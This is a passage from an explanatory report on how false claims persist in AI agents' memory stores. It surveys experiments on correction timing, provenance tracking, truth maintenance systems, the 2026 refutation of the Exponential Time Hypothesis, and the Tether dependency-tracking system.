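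| True records added | At the start | At intervals | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Fifteen true records at the start helped more than 45 at the end, which had no effect. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and the differences with five records are too small to mean much. But the schedules ranked in the same order in a much larger repeat, with 45 true records and 220 runs per schedule. Even with early records, the average store ended at 59% of the highest possible false share, compared with 67% with regular records and 77% with late ones.

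Part of the reason is arithmetic. Adding a true record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1), which cuts it by 9% when the store has ten records but only 0.6% when it has 160. If somebody adds 15 true records to a store of ten records, nine of them false, the false share drops from 90% to 36% (9/25). If they wait until the store has 160 records, 144 of them false, adding 15 true records reduces the false share only to 82% (144/175).

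Early records also affect the agent's later answers, which records added at the end can't do. The models copied the error less often when they retrieved fewer false records, so a true record that arrives early can lead to further true answers.

The stores in this experiment covered a single topic and contained the error from the start. A working agent keeps meeting new topics, and the arithmetic depends on how many records there are about each one. An operator who used every available check in the agent's first week would have none left for a topic that came up in the tenth. The sensible equivalent of an early check is probably to verify the first few claims about each new topic before the agent builds on them. The experiment also selected records at random, whereas a system that always retrieves the records most similar to the question might never show the agent the true ones.

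### Keeping observations and discarding conclusions

An agent can also avoid storing its conclusions. Wang and colleagues, whose paper *More Memory, Worse Agents* described how a deleted rule can come back, tested a design that does this.

Suppose an agent that does household tasks wrongly concludes that mugs are always in cupboards. From then on it searches only cupboards, so all its successful runs show a mug in a cupboard, and it draws the same conclusion from them again. Every record is accurate, but the agent could not have recorded a mug anywhere else because the rule limited where it looked.

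The design, called Anti-Persistence, keeps a record of what the agent did, what it observed and whether it succeeded. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five records of similar tasks, sometimes with one extra success for comparison. It either reads the records directly or first has a model use them to write guidance, which can be a set of useful actions, an overall plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. The system chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, and it discards any guidance after the task.

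Wang and colleagues compared this with agents that stored only records, only rules, or both. They also tested Reflexion, an older method in which agents write reflections on their attempts. Each agent learned for ten rounds before the final test on new tasks involving household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

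| Model and tasks | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
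| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the best result in seven of the nine rows and the best average, 59.9% against 53.5% for records alone. It also needed the fewest model calls on average of the four memory designs. With Gemma, it lost narrowly to Reflexion on household tasks, where both methods were close to the maximum, and to storing both records and rules on science tasks, where results varied between runs by more than the gap. Neither loss is clear, and some of the wins are just as narrow.

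Storing rules alongside records was usually worse than storing records alone. With Llama on science tasks, it was even worse than having no memory, which gave 9.4%.

In a more direct comparison, storing the same kind of guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it lowered success in all four combinations tested, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. This doesn't prove that stored errors led to new ones, because a stored rule can also do harm when it appears in a task it doesn't suit. Nor does it show that agents should never store conclusions, since Zhu and colleagues kept their lessons and still improved performance, though on different tasks and after a review.

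Anti-Persistence removes the stored rule but not its effects on the record. If temporary guidance leads the agent to search only cupboards, the agent still stores a record of that search, and a later model may draw the same conclusion from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. Their records show what happened but don't establish that the agent's actions or explanations were right.

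### Which checks add outside information?

A check adds information about a claim if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. The majority check fails this test when the store is full of copies of an error, because the error would pass anyway. Asking one model the same question five times also adds little, because a model that gets the answer wrong once will probably repeat the mistake.

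ConsistencyGate adds information when it rechecks the original document or tool output, so it can catch the agent's copying mistakes but not mistakes in the source. Execute-Distill-Verify gets outside information from the task, through written rules, rejected payments and fresh attempts by different models. Its reviewers reread that evidence and vote, and the value of the vote depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. Anti-Persistence also relies on outside information about whether each task succeeded. The benchmarks report this automatically, but an agent at work may never find out.

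Only the experiment on timing supplied the truth directly, which was possible because the researchers had invented it. An operator has to find the truth some other way. If a note says the payments service rejects files over one megabyte, several models could read the log of the failed upload and all agree that the note is reasonable. Uploading a two-megabyte file would take less work and would show whether the note is true.

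## Does recording where a claim came from protect against error?

An engineer who doubts the agent's note about the payments service's upload limit can check it against the log of the failed upload if the memory store links the two. Without that link, she can't tell whether the agent measured the limit or guessed it.

### What a provenance record holds

A useful provenance record includes the original evidence and identifies who or what derived the claim from it, when, and from which other inputs. It also separates what the agent observed, what it inferred, and what others told it.

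In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard vocabulary for such records. Wang and colleagues drew on it for their June 2026 survey of ways to trace what agents do. PROV has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a note. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, such as a person, an organisation or a program.

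In the payments example, the upload log and the note are entities, and the activity is the step in which the AI agent summarised the log. Four PROV relations connect them:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| summarising step | used | upload log |
| note | was generated by | summarising step |
| note | was derived from | upload log |
| summarising step | was associated with | AI agent |

A developer can also record the time of the step and label the log as observed and the note as inferred. An engineer who follows the links would then see that nobody had tested the limit.

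The provenance record can be wrong, especially if a model writes it. Software can automatically log which records the model was given, but not which ones it relied on. Wang and colleagues therefore mark the logged connections as "candidate" links, meaning that one record may have contributed to another without necessarily supporting it.

Their survey lists the history of stored memories among the problems that still need research. It covers 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which tests a complete chain of provenance. Few of the systems have any reported protection against later tampering with their records. The researchers found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

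### Three systems that keep their sources

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory product that stores each message unchanged, with its speaker and time, before deriving any facts from it. Ordinary code extracts exact values such as dates, prices and version numbers, and a language model then proposes facts. The product accepts a fact only if the source has similar wording, the exact values match, the subject appears in the source, and the fact keeps any negation or expression of doubt. In one audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts.

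Eywa links each accepted fact to its source, so a developer can return to the original message if the fact turns out to be wrong. By default, though, it retrieves the short facts without the original messages. An agent could therefore act on a bad summary without reading the evidence against it, even though both are stored in the same place.

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) stores every item with its origin (such as a dialogue, a document or an inference), a time and a pointer to the evidence. When answering a question, the system may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to answer if those items don't support every claim in the answer.

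Zhu and Wu's claim that this rule makes fabrication "structurally excluded" is too strong. Software can enforce the first half of the rule by refusing citations to unopened items, but deciding whether an item supports a claim takes judgement. A model can misread an item it has opened, just as scientists cited papers on beta amyloid for things those papers did not show. The rule also doesn't catch false items. If the store wrongly records that Alice is an administrator, an answer that cites this record passes.

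*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) presents P-Mem, a research system that also records how a value has changed. Suppose a client's budget is $30,000, a later message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the client says the increase was a mistake. A store that overwrites old values no longer has the $30,000 figure. A plain archive still has it but doesn't record that the $50,000 replaced it. P-Mem stores that link and can follow it back to the earlier value.

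### What their scores measure

Joshi, and separately Zhu and Wu, report results on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations. They all work for the companies that make these products. Eywa answered 90.2% of 1,540 LoCoMo questions correctly and scored 88.2% on a version of LongMemEval. Agent Zero Memory scored 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval. The models and scoring methods differ, so the gap between the scores is weak evidence that one product is better.

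These scores mainly measure recall. The right answer is whatever the conversation contains, so a system that stored a user's false statement and repeated it would get full marks. Joshi leaves LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions out of Eywa's main score, as other developers do. Those questions come closer to testing whether a system will accept a false assumption, because the right response is to decline to answer.

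P-Mem's tests come closer to measuring resistance to error. On questions about facts that had changed, removing superseded messages from what the model read cut the share of outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%. In another test, the memory adopted a wrong value and then received a retraction. P-Mem restored the earlier value every time, while a memory that overwrites never did. But until the retraction arrives, P-Mem gives the wrong value like any other system.

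Provenance was more directly useful for finding out why an answer was wrong. Joshi could trace all 59 of Eywa's failures on LongMemEval to a stage. In 27 cases the system had not retrieved the fact, and in 12 it had never extracted it from the conversation. In another 12 it retrieved the fact but dropped it before it reached the model. These failures need different fixes, but the overall score doesn't distinguish them.

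### What a reader can learn from a source label

Joshi concedes that provenance shows whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true. If a user says something false or sarcastic, Eywa can still record who said it and when, and its link to the message will be accurate.

A source label helps a reader judge whether a claim is true only if it appears at different rates on true and false claims. Suppose 60% of an agent's true records come from logs and 40% from conversations, while 20% of its false records come from logs and 80% from conversations. The label "log" then multiplies the odds that a record is true by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the label "conversation" multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 60% of the false records also came from logs, neither label would change the odds.

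Joshi's concession follows from this. A link to a source lets the reader ask how often the source is right about such things, instead of whether the claim is true. That question is often easier, but the link doesn't contain the answer, so somebody has to know the source's record or check it.

Chen and colleagues tested source labels, which mark each record's origin, in the loop where an agent keeps answering one question from its stored answers. They expected the labels to help when nine of a store's ten original records were false, but the labels did so in only two of five models. One model's chance of copying an error fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. Origin was a poor guide to truth in these stores because most of the original records were false and the agent's own answers could be only as good as the records it happened to read. An agent that distrusted its own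 answers would have fallen back on those original records.

The researchers then controlled how well the labels matched the truth. All five models did best with accurate labels, worse with scrambled ones and worst with misleading ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that marking records changes outcomes only when the mark correlates with truth, but their results don't fully support this. Scrambled labels carry no information, so they should have made no difference, yet in every model they led to results closer to those of misleading labels than of accurate ones. A useless label can apparently do harm, perhaps because the model uses it anyway. When the researchers added two intermediate levels of accuracy, no model improved steadily from one level to the next. They ran each model only a few times, always on invented facts.

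The same reasoning explains why labels worked so well in Gracia's experiment with European Union laws, where the word "correction" reliably identified the right passage. An informative label can still fail if the model ignores it, and most of the models in Kwon's tests treated "a user states" much like a plain assertion.

### Counting each origin once

Source labels are a weak guide to whether a single claim is true, but links from each record to the ones it was derived from can show how much separate evidence a group of claims has. Software can follow these links back to each record's original source, such as a log or a message, and count the distinct sources.

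Suppose five notes give the upload limit as one megabyte. Three are summaries of the same log, the fourth comes from a second agent that read one of those summaries, and the fifth comes from a developer's message. The links trace back to only two sources, the log and the message. If each source is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier calculation with five sources, the odds that the limit is correct are at most 16 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1.

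The odds may be lower still because the links don't trace a claim back to before it entered the store. If the developer learned the limit from the agent in a conversation the store didn't record, the message is another copy but looks like a separate starting point. Similarly, the two books that credited Malcolm Thornhill with the cardboard box look like separate starting points because neither gives a source. The number of distinct origins is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent sources, and only if the links inside the store are complete.

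None of the scores above measures whether a system can recognise that observations share an origin. P-Mem adds one to a value's support count whenever a new observation agrees with that value, although Qin and Lu did not use these counts to rank values in their experiments. A system that ranked values by these counts would favour repeated values unless it first grouped the observations by origin.

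### Finding circular support

Derivation links can also reveal a claim that supports itself. For example, after somebody deletes the upload-limit note, an agent infers the limit from the file-splitting code and writes the note again. If the store has kept a trace of the deleted note, software can follow the links from the new note to the code and from the code to the old note. Because the code was based on the old note, it adds no evidence for the limit. Wikipedia editors make a similar check when they look for a source older than the edit. Software can also follow the links in the other direction to list what depends on the claim.

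Each record derives only from earlier ones, so individual records never form a circle. The circle appears only when software recognises that the old and new notes make the same claim, which is difficult if their wording differs. P-Mem had this problem with the names a model gave to facts. In one test, it created 346 entries, of which only 239 were distinct, because the model had given the same attribute different names. Qin and Lu reduced the duplication by finding similar names and asking a model whether they meant the same thing.

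Some records that trace back to a claim are still good evidence about it. An engineer who reads the note and uploads a two-megabyte file acts because of it, but the result depends on the payments service. Software that discarded everything that traces back to the note would discard the best test of it.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by keeping two views of an agent's work. The full graph records everything that influenced the agent's actions. A narrower view keeps only links where one record supplied content to another, supported it or counted against it. The engineer's test counts as fresh evidence in the narrower view because the note prompted the upload but didn't supply its result.

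The narrower view can also hide a bias. If an earlier rule leads an agent to look for mugs only in cupboards, the rule supplies none of the content of the agent's observations, so only the full graph would link those observations to the rule.

### Checking a claim against evidence it did not shape

A search that uses the wording of a claim tends to find copies of it. A search for "Malcolm Thornhill cardboard box" will find the pages that repeated the hoax, while a search for "cardboard box" is more likely to find general histories of packaging.

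*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used the second kind of search to audit encyclopaedia articles written by language models. Three models wrote roughly 1.3 million articles using only what they had learned in training. Another model extracted up to ten factual claims from each article in a sample. The system then searched for evidence using only the name of the article's subject, so the article's content could not influence the results. The model that extracted the claims judged whether the evidence supported each one, refuted it or was insufficient to decide.

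Saeed and Razniewski used Wikipedia as evidence where it covered the subject, and otherwise searched 133 selected websites. The table gives results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. "Links away" is the number of links between an article and the one the model started from. Subjects further away tend to be more obscure.

| Articles checked | Subjects with evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
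|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, against Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| One link away, against Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links away, against Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Not on Wikipedia, against selected websites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the model does not make more false statements about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover what it has learned about them. The results don't establish this, because a page that never mentions a detail can't refute it. A detail about a little-known person would usually count as "insufficient" whether it was true or invented. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper about the project's website, they acknowledge that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure facts from plausible inventions.

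More evidence can settle some claims that a single source can't. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims from an article about the annual meeting of a society for language research, but lacked enough evidence to judge the other six. The selected websites supported five of those six.

The judging model also made mistakes. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and found only 24 of the claims to be refuted. By that standard, at least nine of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong.

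The article could not have influenced the Wikipedia page, but Wikipedia very probably influenced the article, since developers commonly train models on it. A "supported" verdict from the audit may therefore mean only that the model reproduced Wikipedia correctly. Until July 2022, such an audit could have found support for the false claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. The search of selected websites excludes Wikipedia and its mirrors, but not a newspaper that took a fact from Wikipedia without saying so.

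An agent could check its own notes in a similar way. To check the upload limit, it would search for the payments service by name and exclude every record derived from the note. Without provenance it can't tell which records to exclude, so the search might return the file-splitting code alongside the service's documentation, and the code would seem to confirm the limit.

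## How can a failed premise take its conclusions with it?

When a source fails, a program can follow derivation links forward from it to find which conclusions should also be withdrawn. Computer scientists designed such programs in the 1970s and 1980s and called them truth maintenance systems. A separate problem-solving program draws the conclusions and reports its reasons for each. The truth maintenance system stores those reasons and tracks which conclusions still have support.

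### Six claims about an upload

Suppose an agent's memory store holds these claims about the payments service.

| Short name | Claim | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The service rejects files over one megabyte | The log of a failed upload |
| Size | The monthly report is five megabytes | A file listing |
| Connection | The office connection often drops during long uploads | The network log |
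| Rejection | The service will reject the report if the agent sends it whole | Limit and Size together |
| Splitting | The agent should send the report in pieces | Rejection; or, separately, Size and Connection together |
| Upgrade | The company should pay for a higher upload limit | Rejection |

If Limit is false, nothing supports Rejection or Upgrade any longer. Splitting is still good advice, because a five-megabyte upload may well fail on a connection that keeps dropping.

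In 1979, Jon Doyle described a system that reaches this result by marking each claim "in" (currently believed) or "out". A claim is in as long as at least one of its justifications holds. A justification can require some claims to be in and others to be out, so a program can accept a claim until it has evidence against it. For example, Limit could be in as long as the log of the failed upload is in and the claim "a larger file got through" is out.

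An engineer now uploads a two-megabyte file, and it gets through. The only justification for Limit fails, so Limit goes out. Rejection goes out because it depended on Limit, and Upgrade goes out because it depended on Rejection. Splitting loses one justification but keeps the other, so it stays in.

A claim that is out may still be true. The system keeps it on file with its justifications, so if the engineer finds that her test file was really half a megabyte, the system can restore Limit, Rejection and Upgrade without deriving them again. After a change, the system sets aside every claim that might be affected and readmits only those whose support isn't circular. If the upload-limit note and the file-splitting code were each the only reason for the other, both would go out.

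In a later summary, Doyle pointed out that the method applies to any information a program has computed from other information, not only to beliefs.

### Labels made of assumptions

The 1979 system works with one set of beliefs at a time. To compare what follows if the upload limit is real with what follows if it isn't, a program has to switch the assumption and update everything that depends on it. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) avoids this by labelling each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions sufficient to establish it. In the example, the assumptions are Limit, Size and Connection.

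| Claim | Label | Label without Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | {Limit, Size} | empty |
| Splitting | {Limit, Size}, {Size, Connection} | {Size, Connection} |
| Upgrade | {Limit, Size} | empty |

The system builds a label by combining the assumptions behind each reason. If someone also derived Splitting from Rejection and Connection, the combined set would be {Limit, Size, Connection}, which the system would discard because {Limit, Size} is already enough. To find what holds without Limit, the system ignores every set that contains Limit, without recomputing anything.

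The labels also show how separate the lines of support are. Size appears in both sets for Splitting, so if the report turns out to be tiny, the advice to split it loses all its support at once. But labels can become very long, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added assumption. Three assumptions allow eight sets, and 30 allow more than a billion.

### Removing too little or too much

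Deleting only Limit leaves Rejection and Upgrade in the store, and the company may pay for a higher limit it doesn't need. But deleting everything that ever depended on Limit also removes Splitting. The agent then sends the whole report, the connection drops, and the agent may repeat the original mistake of concluding from the failure that the service has a size limit.

In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the loss from both mistakes in a small example. A piece of software may or may not be finished, an audit may or may not have a valid receipt, and a joint release needs both conditions to hold. Each condition is independently true half the time. A wrong decision adds a loss of 1/4 for the software, 1/4 for the audit and 1/2 for the release. The agent has an accurate plan, and then a notice arrives that invalidates any audit receipt.

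If the agent leaves its plan alone, it is wrong about the audit half the time and wrong about the release a quarter of the time, for an average loss of

1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4.

If it resets everything, it gets the audit and the release right but repeats finished software work half the time, for an expected loss of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Correcting only the receipt and whatever followed from it has an expected loss of zero.

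Resetting is the less harmful mistake here only because of the losses assigned to each error. If redoing the software had a loss of 3/5 and the other two errors 1/5 each, the average loss would be 0.15 for leaving the plan alone and 0.30 for resetting it. An operator who can't trace dependencies therefore has no general rule for which mistake to prefer.

### Which belief should go?

Suppose the agent sends the whole report by accident and it arrives safely. Rejection must then be false, and because its label is {Limit, Size}, at least one of those assumptions is false too. De Kleer's system records that the two can't both hold and removes every set that contains both, but it doesn't identify which is false.

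In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a logical theory of how to change one's beliefs, now known as AGM after their initials. They set out conditions that any reasonable method of adding or removing a belief should meet, guided by the idea of giving up as little as possible. If new information is consistent with what someone already believes, for instance, they should add it and drop nothing. In the example, this idea protects Connection, which had nothing to do with the contradiction. It leaves open whether to drop Limit or Size. For that, the theory needs a ranking of which beliefs matter more, and the ranking has to come from outside the logic. (Here somebody could simply look up the size of the file.)

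The theory also differs from truth maintenance because it records no reasons, only a set of statements and what follows from them. After giving up Limit, someone could keep Upgrade without breaking any of the theory's conditions, because the remaining beliefs don't contradict Upgrade. A truth maintenance system would withdraw Upgrade for lack of support. Minimal change alone can therefore preserve a conclusion that has lost its only reason, and many hardened errors survive this way.

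### A premise with its name on it

Researchers in computational complexity, who study how much time problems require, have long stated their premises in their theorems. They want to prove that no algorithm can solve certain problems quickly, but they lack the tools to prove strong results of this kind outright, as Lance Fortnow noted in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). Instead, they prove that a problem is hard if some widely believed hypothesis is true.

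One such hypothesis was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, a better algorithm might reduce the exponent to a fixed fraction of *n*, but no algorithm can reduce it below a certain fraction.

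In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH, and OpenAI's came with a computer-checked proof. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*),

which eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n*. The refutation affected hundreds, perhaps thousands, of results, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

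Fortnow gives several examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One theorem concerns cliques, groups of points in a network that are all joined to one another. If ETH is true, finding the largest clique among *n* points takes exponential time. The proof shows how to turn any fast algorithm for cliques into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. That method still works, so the conditional theorem is still true, but it is no longer a reason to think that cliques are hard to find. Fortnow adds that the failure of ETH doesn't make its implications false. In truth maintenance terms, the conclusions have lost this justification, and whether each one should still be believed depends on the other evidence.

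The conclusion about cliques happens to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that a program can translate efficiently into 3-SAT, so the new algorithm speeds them up too. One is finding the largest group of points in a network with no two joined. Swapping the joined and unjoined pairs turns this into the clique problem. Most of the problems studied in that paper also require the chosen points to form a connected network. Writing that condition in the natural way takes about *n* log *n* variables, which makes the exponent about *n* × √(log *n*) × log log *n*. This exceeds *n*, so the translation gives no speed-up and leaves open whether those problems are hard.

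### Finding other support

Many of the lost results have a slightly weaker replacement. Brunner and colleagues went back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which in effect rules out exponents that are a fixed power of *n* below 1, such as *n*^0.99. The new algorithm's exponent is smaller than *n* but eventually larger than *n*^0.99, so it doesn't contradict SH. The old methods for translating between problems still apply, and the table shows the results they give.

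| Problem | Exponents that ETH ruled out | Exponents that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of unjoined points among *n* | all that grow more slowly than *n* | *n*^0.99 |
| Round trip through *n* points in a network without crossing lines | all that grow more slowly than √*n* | *n*^0.49 |
| Clique with one point from each row of a *k* × *k* grid | all that grow more slowly than *k* log *k* | *k*^0.99 |

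The powers 0.99 and 0.49 are examples, and SH also rules out powers closer to 1 and 1/2. But we can't use it to distinguish *k* from *k* log *k*, so some precision is lost unless another premise supplies it.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, looks for a premise to replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The premise in the title is that no algorithm can find a clique of *k* points among *n* in time *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*, where the power *c* stays the same however large *k* is. ETH implied this premise, but the premise can be true without ETH. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implied ETH, so it failed too. Molter collected results that earlier work had already made recoverable and proved seven new ones. Six of the new results have the same form of exponent as under ETH, but they rule out only algorithms for which one can calculate how large an input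 must be before a given saving appears.

A *WIRED* headline, quoted by Brunner and colleagues, said that decades of research had become "irrelevant", making the mistake of discarding everything that depended on a failed premise. Earlier press reports had made the opposite mistake of leaving out a condition. They said it was impossible to improve on the standard method for measuring how much two texts differ, but the result depended on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. In 2016 Fortnow discussed a complaint about these reports by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove such hypotheses soon. A reader who remembered only "impossible" would have had no reason to reconsider the claim ten years later.

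The practical conclusion that large cases of 3-SAT are slow to solve survives even without a replacement hypothesis. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the algorithm gives programmers no new reason to expect otherwise.

### When all the supports fail together

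In *Matching triangles and basing hardness on an extremely popular conjecture*, Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu tried to make hardness results "less conditional" by proving results that hold if at least one of three hypotheses is true. One was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The others concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero (3SUM) and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP). De Kleer's system would label such a result with three separate sets of assumptions, any one of which is enough to support it.

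All three hypotheses were refuted in about a month. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists the refutation of ETH and an Anthropic algorithm that solves 3SUM in time *n*^1.9992, when the 3SUM hypothesis ruled out any fixed power below 2. Another solves APSP with whole-number distances in time *n*^2.9995, below the supposed limit of *n*^3.

If each hypothesis had a 90% chance of being true and the three were independent, the chance that all three were false would be one in a thousand. They probably weren't independent. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, had drafted his reasons for believing them two years earlier, and his main reason for all three was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without success. AI systems that could search in new ways weakened that reason for all three. No theorem listed "people would have found it by now" as an assumption,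 so no label could have shown that belief in all three hypotheses relied on it.

Gasarch suggests new hypotheses with lower limits, such as *n*^1.5 for 3SUM, and jokes that they will last until an AI finds an algorithm that takes *n*^1.499999 time.

### Repairing the proof of a true theorem

The classification of finite simple groups had the opposite problem, because mathematicians were confident of the theorem but could not be sure of every step in its proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem lists them all. The proof is about 15,000 pages long. When Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, one part depended on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that part in 2004.

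The proof also contained a smaller error. It left out a case because it relied on a number that mathematicians had miscalculated for one of the groups, M22. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled that gap in 2008, and the list of groups did not change. A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or from steps already proved. It would have rejected the wrong number, however many experts had relied on it.

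The reasoning in the ETH case was sound but started from a false premise, whereas the theorem about groups was true even though some of the reasoning for it was faulty. A failed justification is therefore a reason to look for another before giving up the conclusion.

### What ordinary records leave out

Both cases were manageable because mathematicians state their premises and have exact rules for what follows from them. Brunner and colleagues could tell whether a theorem needed ETH by reading its statement and proof. The reviews that included retracted medical trials only listed the trials as references, so researchers had to redo the calculations to see which conclusions depended on them.

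Notes in an ordinary memory store seldom list all their reasons. The advice to pay for an upgrade presumably also depends on the price, but nobody recorded that, so the system would keep the advice even if the price rose. If the network log were missing from the recorded reasons for splitting the report, the system would withdraw that good advice when it withdrew the false limit. When its records are incomplete, a truth maintenance system makes both of the mistakes it was built to prevent and cannot detect them.

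Everyday evidence also comes in degrees. A proof fails if it loses a necessary premise, but an average of 20 trials may barely change if one trial is discarded. Marking the average "out" would be too drastic and leaving it "in" could be wrong, so somebody has to recalculate it.

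## Does dependency tracking work when a language model records the reasons?

A truth maintenance system needs to know the reasons for each conclusion, and a language model that writes an agent's notes could record them as it writes. Two studies from October 2026 tested this, one on software releases and one on medical papers. When the model recorded the reasons properly, ordinary code withdrew almost every conclusion that had lost its support. Most of the remaining errors came from reasons or failures that the model had omitted or recorded in the wrong form.

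### A revoked key

An agent that publishes software may have to run a slow or expensive check on each item first, so it saves work by remembering which items have passed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a memory can mislead an agent even when every record was true when it was written.

In one of their simulated histories, a user gives the agent a list of parts. A library called grouse uses a model called aspen, whose maker signed it with onyx, a cryptographic key that lets others confirm who released a file. The agent checks all three, they pass, and its memory store records each result. In session 23, the user mentions in passing that onyx has a security problem and its owner has revoked it. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse.

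An item passes only if everything it depends on passes, so grouse now fails. But the agent retrieves only about ten records for the request. They include the statement that grouse passed but nothing about the onyx key, because the request doesn't mention onyx and the security notice didn't mention grouse. The agent publishes grouse without checking it.

### Why a better reader would not help

Suppose two memory stores are identical except that one records the revocation of onyx. If the agent retrieves the same ten records from both, and none concerns onyx, it reads the same text and must make the same decision in both cases (or, if it chooses at random, have the same chance of each decision). But it should publish grouse if the key is good and hold it back if the key is bad. To be right in both cases, the agent has to run the check again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

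The agents in the experiments behaved as this argument predicts. With a memory of separate facts, an agent decided on 657 failing items from memory alone, with no record about the failed part in view, and published 645 of them. When a record about the failed part was in view, it still published 199 of 318, so it often didn't connect the facts in the chain. Even when both the agent and the model that wrote its notes had the entire store, with eight times as much text to read, the agent published 25% of the items that failed because of something they depended on.

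### How Tether follows the reasons

News of a failure may arrive long after the conclusions it affects. The reasons for a conclusion, however, are usually in view when the agent reaches it. Tether, the system that Wang and colleagues built, takes advantage of this in three steps:

1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and a few retrieved records, then updates the store. For each result of a check, it lists the exact versions of the items that the result rests on.
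2. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If anything that grouse rests on, directly or indirectly, has a record of failure, the code presents the result for grouse as "not established". It does the same if the store mentions a newer version of one of those parts.
3. The agent sees no passing result for grouse, so it checks the library again.

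The agent never sees the links. The code leaves the stored result unchanged and repeats its search at every reading, so the result for grouse counts again once all its support is restored. Following the links takes about a tenth of a millisecond and needs no language model.

### How much safer and how much cheaper?

The researchers tested Tether with FALLOUT, a program they built to generate long histories about software, research and manufacturing. A language model writes the user's messages without being told the purpose of the experiment. The main set has 60 simulated worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an item. In 1,364 of those decisions, the item failed because of something it depended on. The agents ran on gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, and had instructions to reuse anything already established in their memory.

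| Memory | Share of the 1,364 failing items published | Checks per item, all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The memory of separate facts is Tether without the links, so the links account for the difference between 61.9% and 0.3%. Without them, the agent did worse the further an item was from the failure, publishing 55% of the failing items one step away and 71% of those three or more steps away.

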